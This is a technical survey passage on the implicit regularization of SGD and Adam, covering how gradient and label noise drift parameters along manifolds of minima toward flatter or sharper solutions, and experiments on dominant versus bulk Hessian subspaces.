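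Li and colleagues use the limit to prove that label noise can improve generalization. They study a linear model with d weights, each written as a difference of squares, uⱼ² − vⱼ². The trace of H is a weighted sum of the terms uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given weight, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals the weight's absolute value. The drift therefore moves the parameters toward solutions with a small sum of absolute weights, which tend to be sparse.

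If only κ of the true weights are non-zero, SGD with label noise recovers them from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, for any initialization outside a set of zero volume. Gradient descent from a very large initialization needs a number proportional to d. The best solutions have some uⱼ and vⱼ equal to zero, where the rank of H can drop. These solutions lie on the boundary of the manifold that the theorem covers, so Li and colleagues need a separate argument to show that the drift converges to them.

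### Experiments with label noise

In the clearest experiment, Blanc and colleagues try to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. They write the matrix as UUᵀ, where U is a full 100 × 100 matrix. A symmetric matrix of this size has 5,050 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. Here the trace of H is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, and reducing that sum favours low-rank matrices.

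Blanc and colleagues initialized U as the identity matrix and ran SGD with and without label noise. The training error quickly fell to zero in both cases. The test error levelled off at a high value without label noise, but with label noise it continued to fall to zero, over a time inversely proportional to η², as the theory predicts.

Blanc and colleagues also trained small ReLU networks on the same twelve points from ten random starts. Label noise removed the differences between the networks, and all ten learned simple interpolations that were nearly straight wherever the points lay nearly on a line. Blanc and colleagues prove a matching result for two-layer ReLU networks with one input. If the function switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require, a small change to the weights can lower the regularizer without changing any training output.

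The time course in these networks also fits the theory. The training loss first dropped close to zero, and the curve that the network computes became shorter only much later. Its final length was about 4.3 with label noise, compared with 5.2 without. The effect disappeared when only one layer had trainable weights. Such a model is linear in its parameters, so its Hessian is the same at every solution and there is no flatter solution to move to.

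Damian and colleagues tested a much larger network, the image classifier ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. They began at two solutions that classified all training images correctly but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76 per cent. The other came from training the network on random labels and then on the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48 per cent. They then trained with batches of 256, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2.

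From both starting points, the trace of H fell and test accuracy rose. The first run reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. Higher learning rates strengthened the effect. In theory, momentum of 0.9 makes the regularizer ten times stronger, and test accuracy was higher with it than without momentum.

These runs show that label noise can move the parameters away from a poor solution, but they test the slow drift less directly than the matrix problem does. Under cross-entropy, flipping labels changes the average loss as well as adding noise, because the best prediction is no longer completely certain. Some of the early movement may therefore be ordinary descent towards a new minimum. The close correlation between trace and test accuracy also does not establish that the lower trace caused the improvement.

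*Learning the identity* (2026) compares the final weights with a quantitative prediction. It trains two-layer linear residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, to reproduce a two-dimensional input. The label noise has variance λ in one output and 2 − λ in the other. The network has to reproduce the input equally accurately in both directions, but how much each layer contributes should differ between them.

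For the quieter output, the theory predicts a singular value (the factor by which a layer stretches one direction) of λ^(1/4) in the first layer and λ^(−1/4) in the second. For λ = 0.0001, these are 0.1 and 10. In ten runs per setting, the learned values settled near the predictions, and halving the learning rate shrank the remaining gap. For λ = 0, the predicted drift takes the first layer's singular value toward zero and makes the second's grow without limit, while the network's output stays the same.

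### Experiments without label noise

Wei and Schwab looked for the drift in ordinary minibatch training. They trained two image classifiers, Preact-ResNet18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 500. They used cross-entropy with slightly softened labels, so that a true minimum exists.

SGD's position always includes fluctuations in the range, so they first had to remove these. Starting from each recorded state, they trained with full-batch gradients until the loss fell below about 0.005, the lowest value SGD had reached. This gave a point near the valley floor for each state. They then checked the loss at ten places on the straight line between neighbouring points and added intermediate states wherever it was too high.

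The resulting paths had 2,700 points for ResNet18 and 4,020 for VGG16. After the first few epochs, the training loss stayed close to zero along both paths, so SGD was moving within a connected valley. The estimated trace of H fell on average along both paths. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

In another test, they deliberately started SGD from poor solutions. To find these, they trained networks on a mixture of correctly labelled images and images with shuffled labels, then used gradient descent on only the correctly labelled images to reach a minimum. When they continued with SGD on those images, the validation loss and the trace fell on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

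These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but Wei and Schwab did not compare the speed of the changes in the large networks with η²‖∇T‖²/4B. Other mechanisms can also lower the trace. For example, instability in the range can move the parameters to flatter minima without any slow drift. On the CIFAR-10 paths, the trace kept falling slightly while the validation loss rose, so a lower trace did not always mean better predictions.

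## Which kind of flatness does the noise favour?

Where H has constant rank along a manifold of minimizers Γ, its null space has the same dimension at every point, so gradient noise does not move the parameters towards minima with more null directions. The curvature in the range of H does vary along Γ, and the noise pushes the parameters towards lower values of some measure of it. Which measure it lowers depends on how strong the noise is in each curved direction. Label noise lowers the sum of the nonzero eigenvalues, while isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, lowers their product. If some outputs have noisier labels than others, SGD can settle at a minimum much sharper than the flattest one on Γ.

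### How the noise sets the measure

In the valley loss from the previous section, each range coordinate θᵢ has a curvature λᵢ that depends on the position along the valley floor. Let cᵢ be the variance of the gradient noise along direction i. For small η, θᵢ settles at a variance of ηcᵢ/(2λᵢ), and the average step along the floor is

−(η²/4) Σᵢ (cᵢ/λᵢ) ∇λᵢ.

The ratio cᵢ/λᵢ is the weight of curvature i in the drift. If all the noise lies in one direction, the drift lowers the curvature in that direction, even if other curvatures rise.

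Suppose cᵢ = kλᵢᵃ, with the same k and a everywhere on Γ. The drift then lowers Σᵢ λᵢᵃ for any positive a. For a = 0, the weights are k/λᵢ, and the drift lowers Σᵢ log λᵢ, the logarithm of the product of the λᵢ. The table compares a minimum with non-zero eigenvalues 1 and 10 to one with eigenvalues 4 and 4.

| Noise variance along a direction with curvature λ | Measure that the drift lowers | Eigenvalues (1, 10) | Eigenvalues (4, 4) |
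|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every λ (isotropic) | Product of the λᵢ | 10 | 16 |
| Proportional to λ (label noise) | Sum of the λᵢ (trace) | 11 | 8 |
| Proportional to λ^1.5 | Sum of the λᵢ^1.5 | 32.6 | 16 |
| Proportional to λ² | Sum of the λᵢ² | 101 | 32 |

Isotropic noise favours the (1, 10) minimum, and label noise favours the (4, 4) minimum. Stability also favours (4, 4), because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate of gradient descent and is 4 there, compared with 10 at (1, 10). These comparisons matter only if a path along Γ joins the two minima. Even then, the drift follows the local slope and can stop before it reaches the favoured minimum.

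Zhang and colleagues measured exponents of up to about 1.5 for minibatch noise under cross-entropy. If that power law held across the whole range with a constant k, minibatch noise would penalize the sharpest directions more heavily than label noise does. This comparison is only a rough guide, because their measurements cover single layers and leave out the flattest directions.

A large learning rate has a similar effect. For label noise at any stable η, Damian and colleagues derive the measure

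R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2) = Σᵢ (λᵢ/4 + ηλᵢ²/16 + η²λᵢ³/48 + …).

The higher terms grow with the curvature, and R tends to infinity as ηλᵢ approaches 2, the stability limit. The ranking of two minima by R can therefore change with η. At η = 0.1, eigenvalues (1, 10) give R = 3.72 and (6, 6) give R = 3.57, although (1, 10) has the smaller trace.

### Isotropic noise

Li and colleagues apply their limiting equation to noise with covariance Σ = I, which acts in the null space as well as the range. The parameters then follow

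dY = (Brownian motion on Γ) − ¼ P∇ ln|H|₊ dt,

where |H|₊ is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues and P projects onto the null space. Li and colleagues print ½ as the last coefficient, but their general equation gives ¼, as does the valley calculation.

The random motion and the drift are of the same order, so the parameters never settle. If Γ is bounded, the long-run probability of finding them near a given point is proportional to 1/√|H|₊. This is because the low-loss interval along direction i has a width proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so 1/√|H|₊ is proportional to the volume of the valley's cross-section.

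The resulting preference can be weak. For the two minima in the table, the probabilities differ by a factor of only √(16/10) ≈ 1.26. Stronger noise does not increase this factor, because it speeds up the random motion and the drift equally. Under label noise, by contrast, the trace falls steadily.

### Choosing the noise to lower a chosen measure

Wei and Schwab, in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, turn this calculation round. They choose a function f of the eigenvalues and ask which added noise would lower it. If the variance along eigenvector i is

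cᵢ = λᵢ ∂f/∂λᵢ,

the weight cᵢ/λᵢ equals ∂f/∂λᵢ, and the average step becomes −(η²/4)∇f. The recipe works only if f does not decrease when any eigenvalue grows, because a variance cannot be negative. Choosing the trace gives cᵢ = λᵢ, and choosing the logarithm of the product gives cᵢ = 1. The noise in this recipe acts only in the range, so there is no Brownian motion along the valley floor.

To show the difference, Wei and Schwab use a loss with two curved and two flat coordinates:

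(4 − 2e^(−θ₃² − θ₄²)) θ₁² + e^(−(θ₃ − θ₄)²) θ₂².

The table follows the line θ₃ = s, θ₄ = −s along the valley floor.

| s | Curvature along θ₁ | Curvature along θ₂ | Trace | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.57 | 0.74 | 6.31 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 7.50 | 0.27 |

Noise proportional to the Hessian pushes s towards 0, while isotropic noise in the range pushes it outwards. In simulations from a common starting point, the trace and the product changed as the theory predicts.

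The last row also shows that the product can fall towards zero because a single curvature does, even while the trace rises. Isotropic noise gives more weight to flatter directions, so it can turn a curved direction into a near-null one. That direction then relaxes ever more slowly, and the assumption that it has reached its stationary variance eventually fails.

Wei and Schwab suggest adding such noise during training because the product appears in the Bayesian evidence, a statistical score for comparing models. They tested the idea only on the toy loss. In a large network, the method would require computing the range of H, which depends on the choice of cut-off when the spectrum has no gap.

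### Why the drift need not lower any fixed function

For noise in the range, the general drift is a gradient step on the inner product ⟨H, S⟩ (the sum of the products of matching entries), with S held fixed. Here S again solves HS + SH = Σ. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* calls this a semi-gradient, because the full gradient would also include the change in S along Γ.

The difference between the full gradient and the semi-gradient matters because the parameters can drift even when the full gradient is zero. Taking the trace of HS + SH = Σ shows that ⟨H, S⟩ is always half the total noise variance in the range. For isotropic noise this total is the same everywhere on Γ, so the full gradient is zero, but the parameters still drift towards a smaller product of nonzero eigenvalues. The semi-gradient is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of ln|H|₊ for isotropic noise and of the trace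 of H for label noise. For noise of a general shape, it may not be the gradient of any function.

Take four curved coordinates x₁ to x₄ and two flat coordinates a and b, with the loss

½[(2 + a)x₁² + (2 − a)x₂² + (2 + b)x₃² + (2 − b)x₄²].

Let the weights cᵢ/λᵢ be 1 − b, 1 + b, 1 + a and 1 − a, which are positive as long as a and b lie between −1 and 1. The average step is then (η²/2)b for a and −(η²/2)a for b, so the parameters circle the point a = b = 0. At η = 0.1, one circuit takes about 1,260 steps, while the curved coordinates relax in about 5 steps. No function can fall throughout the circuit, because it would then have a lower value on return to the same point. The trace is 8 everywhere in this example.

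### Adam lowers a different measure

Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides that parameter's step by the square root of the average. Near Γ, the average gradient is close to zero, so the squared gradients come mostly from noise. Under label noise with Σ = kH, their average for parameter j is kHⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the jth diagonal entry of the Hessian. The parameter's effective learning rate is therefore η/√(kHⱼⱼ).

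Now rescale each parameter so that all the effective learning rates become equal. In the new coordinates Adam behaves like SGD with label noise, which lowers the trace of the Hessian. The trace in these coordinates is

Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ/√(kHⱼⱼ).

Adam treats the denominators as fixed, because they come from past gradients. The slope is then Σⱼ ∇Hⱼⱼ/√(kHⱼⱼ), which is proportional to the gradient of Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ. The drift therefore stops where

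tr(Diag(H)^½) = Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ

has no slope along Γ. The proof in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* follows Adam for a number of steps proportional to η⁻². It assumes that the running average of squared gradients also changes over this timescale, so that neither motion is negligible beside the other. Adam's averaging of the gradients themselves has no effect on the drift.

Unlike the trace, this measure depends on how the eigenvectors lie relative to the parameter axes. Suppose both curved directions lie in the plane of two parameters. For eigenvalues (4, 4), the measure is 2 + 2 = 4. For eigenvalues (1, 10), it is 1 + √10 ≈ 4.16 if the eigenvectors lie along the axes, but 2√5.5 ≈ 4.69 if they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, because both diagonal entries of the Hessian are then 5.5.

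The paper also introduces AdamE, a variant of Adam that divides by the average squared gradient raised to the power q instead of ½. AdamE lowers the sum of the Hⱼⱼ^(1−q), which is the trace when q = 0. At q = 0.75, with the eigenvectors along the axes, the (1, 10) minimum has the smaller value, 2.78 against 2.83. Raising q therefore shifts the preference from that of SGD with label noise towards that of isotropic noise. RMSProp lowers the same measure as Adam.

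The analysis does not cover Adam with weight decay, which many practical versions include, or Adam without noise. The paper cites a result that full-batch Adam with its usual settings can drift towards sharper regions over shorter times.

### When SGD selects a sharper minimum

Label noise with covariance proportional to H leads SGD to flatter minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that this result depends on the labels being equally noisy in every output. Their starting point is a theory in which SGD approximately minimizes

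L(θ) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient).

Among points with the same minimal loss, SGD then selects the one where the batch gradients vary least. With full batches, the second term is zero at every minimum, so it does not favour one over another.

The connection to curvature is clearest for squared loss with independent label noise of variance s_c in output c. Let J_c be the gradient of output c with respect to the parameters. For single-example batches, the fluctuation F and the trace T are

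F = Σ_c s_c E‖J_c‖²,  T = Σ_c E‖J_c‖²,

where E averages over the inputs. The trace counts all outputs equally, while the fluctuation counts noisy outputs more. If all the s_c are equal, F is a multiple of T and minimizing one minimizes the other. In general, F lies between s_min T and s_max T. (The paper prints this inequality with F and T exchanged.) The point with the least fluctuation can therefore have a trace up to s_max/s_min times the lowest possible.

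Xu and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a deep linear network, a product of D weight matrices, trained on the noisy outputs of a linear map. Some of its minimizers are arbitrarily sharp, because multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the next by it leaves the output unchanged. But the minimizers with the least fluctuation all have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The sum of these eigenvalues, the trace, contains the inverse of the label-noise covariance, so the least noisy outputs contribute most to the sharpness. Scaling all the noise by the same factor doesn't change the eigenvalues. The trace does grow with the ratio r of the largest noise variance to the smallest, at least in proportion to √r and at most in proportion to r.

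The two-layer network that reproduces its two inputs, described in the previous section, shows how this happens. Let the inputs have unit variance and let the first layer multiply input i by aᵢ, so that the second must multiply it by 1/aᵢ. If the two noise variances s₁ and s₂ add up to 2, then

F = 2 Σᵢ (aᵢ² + sᵢ/aᵢ²),  T = 2 Σᵢ (aᵢ² + 1/aᵢ²).

The trace is smallest when both aᵢ are 1, but the fluctuation is smallest when aᵢ = sᵢ^(1/4). When an output has little label noise, a large second-layer weight on it passes little noise back into the gradient. The large weight also allows a smaller first-layer weight, which reduces the noise in the second layer's gradient.

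| Noise variance of the quieter output | Trace with least fluctuation | Multiple of the lowest trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 24.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.0001 | 204 | 26 |

In this network, the result does not depend on the minimal-fluctuation theory. Let W₁ and W₂ be the layers and G₁ and G₂ their batch gradients. As with x² − y² in the two-parameter example, the first-order terms cancel exactly, and each SGD step changes W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ by

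η²(G₁G₁ᵀ − G₂ᵀG₂).

The drift stops when the two products have equal averages, which again gives aᵢ = sᵢ^(1/4).

Xu and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks with SGD. With equal noise in both outputs, SGD reached the lowest trace that the theory allows. With noise standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, it ended at sharper solutions. The sharpening stopped when they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which supports the view that gradient noise caused it. Small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers also became sharper as the noise grew more unequal, under both squared error and cross-entropy. At very large imbalances the increase levelled off, which Xu and colleagues attribute to runs too short for the slow drift to finish.

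The MNIST result is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the labels and then converted them to probabilities, which changes the average label as well as its variance. Part of the difference in sharpness may therefore come from the networks fitting different targets. They suggest that language models could also sharpen because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they did not test this on a language model.

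These findings contradict the general claim that SGD favours flat minima, but not the earlier theorems on label noise, which cover models with a single output or noise proportional to H. When noise levels differ across outputs, the noise is no longer proportional to H. The limiting equation of Li and colleagues allows noise of any shape, so it already permits drift towards sharper minima.

Minimal fluctuation is not a universal rule either. At a minimum, F is the total noise variance, which is the same everywhere on Γ if the noise is isotropic. Minimizing F would then predict no drift, but the limiting equation gives one. Xu and colleagues also note that their theory holds only to leading order in η, does not describe how training reaches the selected minimum and cannot explain the edge of stability.

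### Does the selected flatness help on new data?

The strongest theoretical evidence comes from the sparse regression problem in the previous section, where SGD with label noise recovers κ non-zero weights out of d from on the order of κ ln d examples. Li and colleagues compare this with gradient descent in the kernel regime, where the initial weights are so large that training hardly changes them in relative terms and the model behaves as if it were linear in its parameters. With n examples, the expected test loss of gradient descent is then at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true weight vector. For d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, that is at least 90 per cent of the squared length, however long gradient descent trains.

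The shape of the noise matters here too. *Shape Matters* (2020) proves that label noise with a suitable learning-rate schedule recovers sparse weights even from a large starting point. In its experiments, minibatch noise also recovered them, but gradient descent without noise did not. Isotropic Gaussian noise biased training too weakly towards solutions with small weights. That fits the isotropic case above, where the random motion along Γ is as large as the drift.

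Adam does better still on this problem. With data entries of ±1, its measure is smallest on Γ where the sum of √|wⱼ| over the fitted weights wⱼ is smallest, whereas SGD's is smallest where the sum of |wⱼ| is smallest. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (½, ½) both have an absolute sum of 1, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 1.41. Adam's measure is therefore lower when the same total weight is concentrated in fewer places.

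*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* reports an experiment with d = 10,000 and κ = 50, so κ ln d is about 460. Adam's test loss dropped sharply towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. AdamE showed the same sudden drop even at small positive q, so the adaptive step sizes probably cause it.

The advantage reverses when the task is to recover a low-rank matrix. The same paper trained products of two and five matrices with label noise, using Adam and SGD on the same data. Adam reduced Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ sharply, but the trace stayed high. The two optimisers had similar training errors, but Adam's test error was worse. In this problem, a small trace roughly corresponds to a small sum of singular values, which favours low rank. Adam's measure has no such connection, because a low-rank matrix need not have small entries along the parameter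 axes. Whether a kind of flatness helps therefore depends on whether it matches the structure of the task.

For deep networks, the evidence comes from a bound on the generalization error, the gap between the loss on new data and on training data. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound, which depends on how the final weights vary over independent training runs. It is small when the weights vary most along flat directions and least along sharp ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an earlier bound increased as the batch size fell, although the true error decreased. The new bound followed the true error and was a few percentage points above it.

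This result concerns the direction of flatness as well as its amount. Two solutions with the same trace can have different bounds if their weights vary along different eigenvectors. Even if the bound tracks the error, flatness may not be the cause of the improvement, because batch size affects many other aspects of training.

### The rescaling objection

Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different curvature. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes no prediction, but it can make the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large. Dinh, Pascanu, Bengio and Bengio proved this in 2017, and Xu and colleagues extended it to a broader class of symmetries. In the two-parameter example, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but their Hessian traces are 2 and about 10,000. The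 two points have the same test error, so no measure that differs between them can predict test error by itself.

The objection also applies to the drift. When label noise moves the parameters from (2, ½) towards (1, 1), every minimizer along the way has xy = 1, so the network computes the same function at each of them. The flattening comes entirely from rescaling and cannot improve generalization. In a large network, a falling Hessian trace may also be partly due to rescaling.

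*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* presents local entropy, which measures how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution, as a way to resolve the ambiguity. But the low-loss volume within a fixed distance of a solution also changes under rescaling. Around the hyperbola xy = 1, the width of the low-loss band is proportional to 1/√(x² + y²), so the band is about 2.8 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (4, ¼).

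A better answer is to compare functions by the lowest trace that any rescaling of their parameters can reach. For the two-parameter model with target t, this lowest value is 2|t|, which depends only on the function. In sparse regression, the same step turns the trace into the sum of absolute weights. For a two-layer linear network, Xu and colleagues' formula gives

2 × (sum of singular values) × √(number of outputs × total input variance),

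where the singular values are those of the map from inputs to outputs, weighted by the inputs' covariance. SGD with equal label noise in every output removes the excess due to rescaling by itself, and it then favours functions for which this minimum is low. With unequal noise it stops at a sharper point, so the trace it reaches also reflects the noise in the labels.

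## Do trained networks learn in the sharp directions or the flat ones?

During SGD training, the gradient points mostly along a few sharp directions, but the loss falls mainly through small, steady steps along the many flatter ones. When researchers remove the sharp components from every update, training continues at about the same speed, at least for small learning rates. The flatter directions in these experiments include many with some curvature, so they are not the same as the null space. Most of the experiments are also done far from any minimum, where the loss can still slope along a direction that has no curvature.

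### The dominant subspace and the bulk

Finding the null space of a large network's Hessian H requires the whole spectrum and a cut-off for treating eigenvalues as zero, which is hard to choose when the spectrum has no gap. Experimenters usually compute only the eigenvectors of H with the k largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. These eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the bulk is everything perpendicular to it.

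At a minimum of the loss, the dominant subspace is only a small part of the Hessian's range, and the bulk contains the rest of the range and the null space. If the earlier classifier with 410,880 weights and 10 classes fits 1,000 images exactly and all 10,000 equations are independent, its dominant subspace has 10 dimensions, and its bulk has 400,880 null directions and 9,990 curved ones.

Researchers compute the split at the current parameters, which need not be a minimum. H can then have negative eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors also belong to the bulk. The loss can also slope along a direction of zero curvature. For the loss 50x² − y, the null space of H is the y-axis, but increasing y lowers the loss at a constant rate. Once x has reached zero, gradient descent moves only along y.

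### Gradients in a tiny subspace

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the dominant subspace. In networks trained with SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training. In their fully connected MNIST network, which has about 90,000 weights, almost all of the gradient then lay in ten directions.

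The dominant subspace also changed little after about the first 100 steps, whereas the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. To cover more cases with less computation, Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg. They estimate that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace. The measured averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, including for networks trained on random labels, with Adam, or on a regression task.

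These findings suggested that learning might happen in the dominant subspace. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of g lies in that subspace, a step using only that part of g should lower the loss almost as much.

Gur-Ari and colleagues support the idea with a solvable model, a linear classifier with two classes whose examples lie at two perpendicular points. It has 2d weights for d inputs, and its Hessian has rank 2. The gradient always lies in the two curved directions, so all learning happens there. But in this model the remaining directions, the bulk, are exactly the null space, so there are no weakly curved directions in which slower learning could take place.

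### Training with only one part of the update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the idea directly. Let P be the projector onto the dominant subspace and g the minibatch gradient. They compared SGD with two modified versions:

Dom-SGD: θ ← θ − ηPg

Bulk-SGD: θ ← θ − η(I − P)g

They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step of Dom-SGD. The main experiments used squared error and batches of 50.

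| Network | Training data | k | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer tanh network, width 200 | 5,000 MNIST images | 10 | 0.01 |
| Three-layer convolutional network, width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer transformer, hidden size 64 | 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment | 2 | 0.001 |

Each run began with ordinary SGD and switched to Dom-SGD or Bulk-SGD once the dominant part made up more than 0.95 of the gradient's length, on a running average. Under Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and later rose slowly. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss about as well as SGD. Dom-SGD also failed to keep reducing the loss with cross-entropy and on two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

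Bulk-SGD can keep more of the gradient than one might expect from the alignment figure. When the dominant part has 0.95 of the gradient's length, the perpendicular part has √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31 per cent of that length. At an alignment of 0.999, the perpendicular part still has about 4 per cent.

The result also holds when several workers train separately and periodically average their weights. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) splits the total movement between two averaging rounds into dominant and bulk parts. Keeping only the bulk part matched standard training and sometimes converged slightly faster, while keeping only the dominant part could not sustain training.

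### Why a large gradient makes little progress

Song and colleagues found that minibatch noise causes the alignment at small learning rates. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace quickly fell to almost zero, and it rose again as soon as they switched back. Yet the two algorithms followed nearly the same path through parameter space.

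They reproduce this with a quadratic loss that has two eigenvalues, 1000 and 1:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The loss L = 500x² + y²/2 is the average of two example losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. With η = 0.0001, gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. Starting from (1, 1), x is about 0.00003 after 100 steps and y is still 0.99, so the gradient points almost entirely along y.

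Single-example SGD also either adds 0.01y to x or subtracts it at every step. These changes keep x fluctuating around zero with a typical size of 0.023y. The gradient along x is 1000 times x, so it is typically 23 times the gradient along y, even though x is close to its best value. At the point (0.01, 0.5), for example, the gradient is (10, 0.5), and its dominant part has 99.9 per cent of its length. The table gives the average change in the loss after one step from that point.

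| Contribution to the change in loss | Update along x only | Update along y only |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.0100 | −0.000025 |
| Curvature | +0.0005 | About 0 |
| Minibatch noise | +0.0125 | About 0 |
| Total | +0.0030 | −0.000025 |

Based on slope alone, a step of SGD should reduce the loss 400 times as much along x as along y, but noise more than cancels the reduction along x. Once x² reaches its long-run average, the increases and decreases in loss along x balance. The small steps along y keep the same sign, so they add up. After 10,000 steps of SGD, y has fallen to 37 per cent of its starting value and the loss to about 14 per cent. Dom-SGD never changes y, so it makes no lasting progress.

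The same model explains the success of Bulk-SGD less well. Bulk-SGD freezes x, so if a run switches to it at (0.01, 0.5), the loss never falls below 0.05. In Song and colleagues' networks, the fluctuations probably added little to the loss, since batches of 50 to 5,000 examples gave similar loss curves. The dominant eigenvectors also turn during training, so a displacement that Bulk-SGD leaves uncorrected at one step may later lie partly in the bulk.

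Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, extend the analysis to any quadratic loss with positive eigenvalues. Let cᵢ be the displacement along eigenvector i and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise along it. An update confined to a set S of eigenvectors lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2 Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ³cᵢ² + Σ λᵢκᵢ²),

where the sums run over S. (The paper's introduction prints λᵢ⁴ in the denominator, but its theorem has λᵢ³.) At the point in the table, this limit is 0.000077 along x and 0.4 along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them, so a dominant update raises the loss and a bulk update lowers it.

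Deng and colleagues also calculate the alignment at which SGD settles. For small η, the share of the squared gradient in the dominant directions approaches the sum of λᵢκᵢ² over those directions divided by the same sum over all directions, where λᵢ is the curvature and κᵢ² the noise variance in direction i. If ten eigenvalues equal 100 and the other 100,000 equal 0.001, noise of equal strength in every direction gives a share of 91 per cent, and noise with variance proportional to curvature gives over 99.99 per cent. Noise in a quadratic valley therefore produces strong alignment, so the alignment does not indicate where the loss is falling.

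At larger learning rates, even full-batch gradients lie mostly in the dominant subspace, because the parameters oscillate across the valley at the edge of stability. Song and colleagues found that full-batch updates confined to that subspace also fail to reduce the training loss in this regime.

Momentum provides further evidence that persistent steps matter more than large ones. With a coefficient of 0.9, a gradient that stays the same builds up to ten times its normal step, while gradients that change sign cancel. Song and colleagues measured the effective learning rate in each subspace, which is how far the parameters moved against the gradient, relative to the gradient's size. For full-batch training of the MNIST network with η = 0.01, momentum raised the average rate in the bulk to 0.1005 and lowered it in the dominant subspace to 0.0012. Across the optimizers they compared, a higher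 rate in the bulk was associated with faster training.

### What the sharp directions contribute

If dominant updates make no lasting progress, an optimizer could discard them. *DOME* (2025) treats the dominant directions as a nuisance that an optimizer can suppress without harming learning. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tested a strict version of this idea by using Bulk-SGD from the first step. The table gives test accuracies for a ReLU network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the Hessian computed on 500 held-out training examples.

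| Learning rate | SGD | Bulk-SGD, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.7% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.05 | 39.7% | 39.4% | 35.1% | 38.1% | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 29.7% | 29.4% |

At the smallest learning rate, removing up to 20 directions reduced accuracy only slightly. At higher rates, training often became unstable, especially when k was large. The sharp directions also seem to matter at the very start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched an MNIST network to Dom-SGD at step 30, it kept improving until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD was slower during that period.

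They trace the instability to rising sharpness. Under SGD, the largest eigenvalues grew and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept growing, including those outside the dominant subspace. In the quadratic approximation, a full-batch bulk update is stable only if the largest remaining eigenvalue, λₖ₊₁, is below 2/η. Removing the k sharpest directions therefore allows a larger η at first, but the update stops being stable if λₖ₊₁ grows to 2/η.

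Song and colleagues observed the same effect, with Bulk-SGD raising the sharpness faster than SGD and Dom-SGD lowering it. The valley loss from the earlier discussion of slow drift gives a reason. This loss is ½λ(v)x², where x is the one sharp coordinate and v is the one coordinate along the floor. Its slope along v is ½λ′x², where λ′ is the derivative of λ. Away from the floor, the Hessian also has an off-diagonal entry λ′x, which tilts its top eigenvector to about (1, λ′x/λ). Projecting the gradient onto this eigenvector gives a dominant part whose component along v is λ′x², so the bulk part's component along v must be −½λ′x².

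A dominant update moves the parameters towards lower curvature twice as fast as a full update, and a bulk update moves them towards higher curvature. With λ = 100, λ′ = 10 and x = 0.1, the components along v are 0.10 for the dominant part and −0.05 for the bulk part, which sum to the full 0.05. In a real network, the average loss also changes along the valley floor, and descending it can raise the sharpness further.

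Fluctuations in the sharp directions thus limit curvature, as in Liao and colleagues' account of the edge of stability. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* derives a correction term for the average effect of these fluctuations. Adding this term to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness trajectory closer to that of SGD.

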